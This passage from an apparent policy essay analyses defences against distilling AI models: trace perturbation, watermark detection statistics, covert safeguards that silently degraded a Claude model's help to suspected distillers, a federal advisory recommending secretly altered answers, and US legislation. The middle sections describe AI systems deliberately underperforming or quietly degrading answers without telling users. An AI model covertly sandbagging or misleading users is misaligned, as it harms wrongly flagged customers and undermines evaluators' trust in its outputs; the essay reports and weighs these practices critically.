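where *λ* sets the strength. At zero, nothing changes. Suppose instead that the right file path has a probability of 95% and a wrong one 5%, and that *λh* is 1 for the wrong path and 0 for the right one. The agent would then choose the wrong path about 12.5% of the time. In an essay, many words can replace one another without harm, but a command often has only one correct form. There is therefore much less room to alter an agent's trace without damaging the work the customer paid for.

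Marking has the same limitation. In a typical text watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. If a student trained on the text picks up even a faint version of this preference, the developer can look for it in the student's outputs. Let *f* be the share of *n* tokens that fall in the favoured half. The evidence, in standard deviations from chance, is

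$$z = 2\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{n}$$

A student model that chose the favoured half 51% of the time would reach *z* = 5 after 62,500 tokens, assuming the tokens are independent. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 3.5 million tests. The test doesn't prevent copying, and a positive result would not prove that the student's developer used false accounts, since marked text can also reach a training set through public web pages.

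WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised in June for invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that altered its responses to suspected distillers, and that such requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch text, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, differs from this account and is better evidence of what the company built. According to that text, customers could already see when Anthropic intervened against distillation. The hidden safeguards instead weakened Claude's help with developing frontier language models, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

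Researchers' main objection in either case is that they can't trust their tests of a model that may be performing badly on purpose. Visible safeguards avoid this problem, but WinBuzzer notes that they may be easier to probe.

In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers, The Next Web reports. The agencies also recommended better detection and sharing intelligence across the industry. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

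When a developer alters its answers to suspected distillers, the share that goes to honest customers instead depends on how common distillation is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If one request in 100 comes from a distiller, about 90% of the altered answers go to distillers. If it is one in 1,000, more than half go to honest customers. These customers may act on a subtly wrong answer, whereas a visible refusal would let them complain or use another model.

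### Restricting who gets the model

Developers can restrict access to a model so that copiers can't collect its traces. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which delayed copiers, but it also gave up two months of business from other customers.

Delaying a model's general release protects the developer's internal lead better than its income. A competitor can start collecting traces on the day of release, so the delay doesn't lengthen the period in which the developer sells a model that no one has copied.

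### What the US government has done

In a memo of 23 April known as NSTM-4, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal message to Beijing. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls the steps reasonable but expects Chinese developers to get past them. He compares them with earlier American responses to intellectual property theft, which he considers ineffective, and regrets that the memo did not mention chip exports.

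Competing developers also hesitate to share details of fraudulent accounts because they don't know what antitrust law allows, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Its author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like the statement they issued on cybersecurity in 2014.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted the capabilities of American closed models, along with the resellers that helped them. The department would publish the distillers' names, and the president could freeze the distillers'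 American assets.

Officials would also have to vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. That vote would cover attacks made after the department's assessment, so companies would have a chance to stop first. The asset freezes could also apply to earlier attacks.

Being on the Entity List may not deter a company from unauthorised distillation. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, more than a year before the company, now known as Z.AI, allegedly distilled GPT-5.5. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek too, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

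These were the main American measures as of late November:

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Commits the government to sharing information and exploring penalties | Issued; no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of distillers, Entity List votes, optional asset freezes | Through committee; not yet law in mid-November |
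| Joint advisory, September | Recommends detection, shared intelligence and covertly altered answers | Published as advice |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for preventing foreign distillation attacks | Proposed in October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models and models derived from them | Not yet law in mid-October |
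| Rule on overseas data centres | Requires licences in order to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips abroad | In effect since 19 November |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Section 1651, which could also affect American developers. The section counts a model as derivative if the outputs used to train it came substantially from a restricted system through distillation. Moonshot is on the restricted list, so Inkling might be covered, depending on whether its initial use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 counts as substantial.

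### Objections to the restrictions

China defended distillation as a neutral technique, and its embassy in Washington dismissed the April accusations as "pure slander". An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls, driven partly by unease over China's open models.

American companies also defend distillation. On 24 July Microsoft organised an open letter that warned policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. OpenAI signed even though its terms forbid customers to distil its models into competitors. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

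The White House makes a similar distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, while covert distillation on an industrial scale is unacceptable. Under the AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill, the federal standards institute, NIST, would first have to define "distillation attack" (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

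Under the Model Theft Act, breaking terms that forbid training another model counts as an attack, even without false accounts. The bill's "entities of concern" also include any foreign person or organisation that attempts such an attack, wherever it is based. On a literal reading, a French university that trained a small research model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could appear on the public list. American researchers fall outside the definition of "entities of concern".

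In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it to systematic extraction combined with deliberate account fraud. She argues that companies' terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they differ between providers, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. She also asks for a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. These changes would help outsiders check Anthropic's accusations, which they can't do now, and the law would still cover the large campaigns.

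Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on text from the internet without asking its authors. Just Security replies that US courts can hold those developers responsible for copyright infringement, and that the distillers used thousands of false accounts to get around explicit restrictions. The distinction between the methods of collection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the developers took the text lawfully.

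### Do restrictions protect a lead?

A developer that loses access to Claude can still learn from open-weight models, which show their full reasoning. A company with a weak model can learn a great deal from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but Moonshot and Z.AI, which made those models, have much less to gain. Effective restrictions should therefore most hurt the followers closest to the frontier. They may also slow everyone who learns from those followers' releases.

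A partial defence may still leave plenty of data. Suppose the reductions that Anthropic reports for reasoning tokens applied to whole exchanges. A 90% cut to the 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign would leave 2.88 million. At 20 exchanges per trace, that is 144,000 traces, more than the roughly 100,000 used for Agents-A1. A 99% cut would leave 14,400 traces, which is still more than Yang and colleagues took from each teacher but probably too few to cover the wide range of skills a frontier model needs.

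Distillers can also move to a less protected provider, so Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. A developer that declines could gain paying customers, at least for a while, but the whole industry would share the damage.

The best evidence that the defences work comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous account, and a model that large could be late for many reasons. Z.AI also kept improving its smaller models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs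 as well as models three or four times that size.

Delaying a rival even briefly could be valuable to a leading developer. In the earlier revenue example, if a model's monthly margin falls from $500 million to $150 million once a rival catches up, each extra month of lead is worth $350 million. That is more than three times the $100 million a developer would earn by selling distillers ten trillion tokens at $10 per million.

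Limits on chips may cause longer delays. The same source told The Business Times that Z.AI still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas data centres could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A follower can replace some of Claude's traces with open models' outputs and its own successful attempts, but it needs chips to generate those attempts and to train on them.
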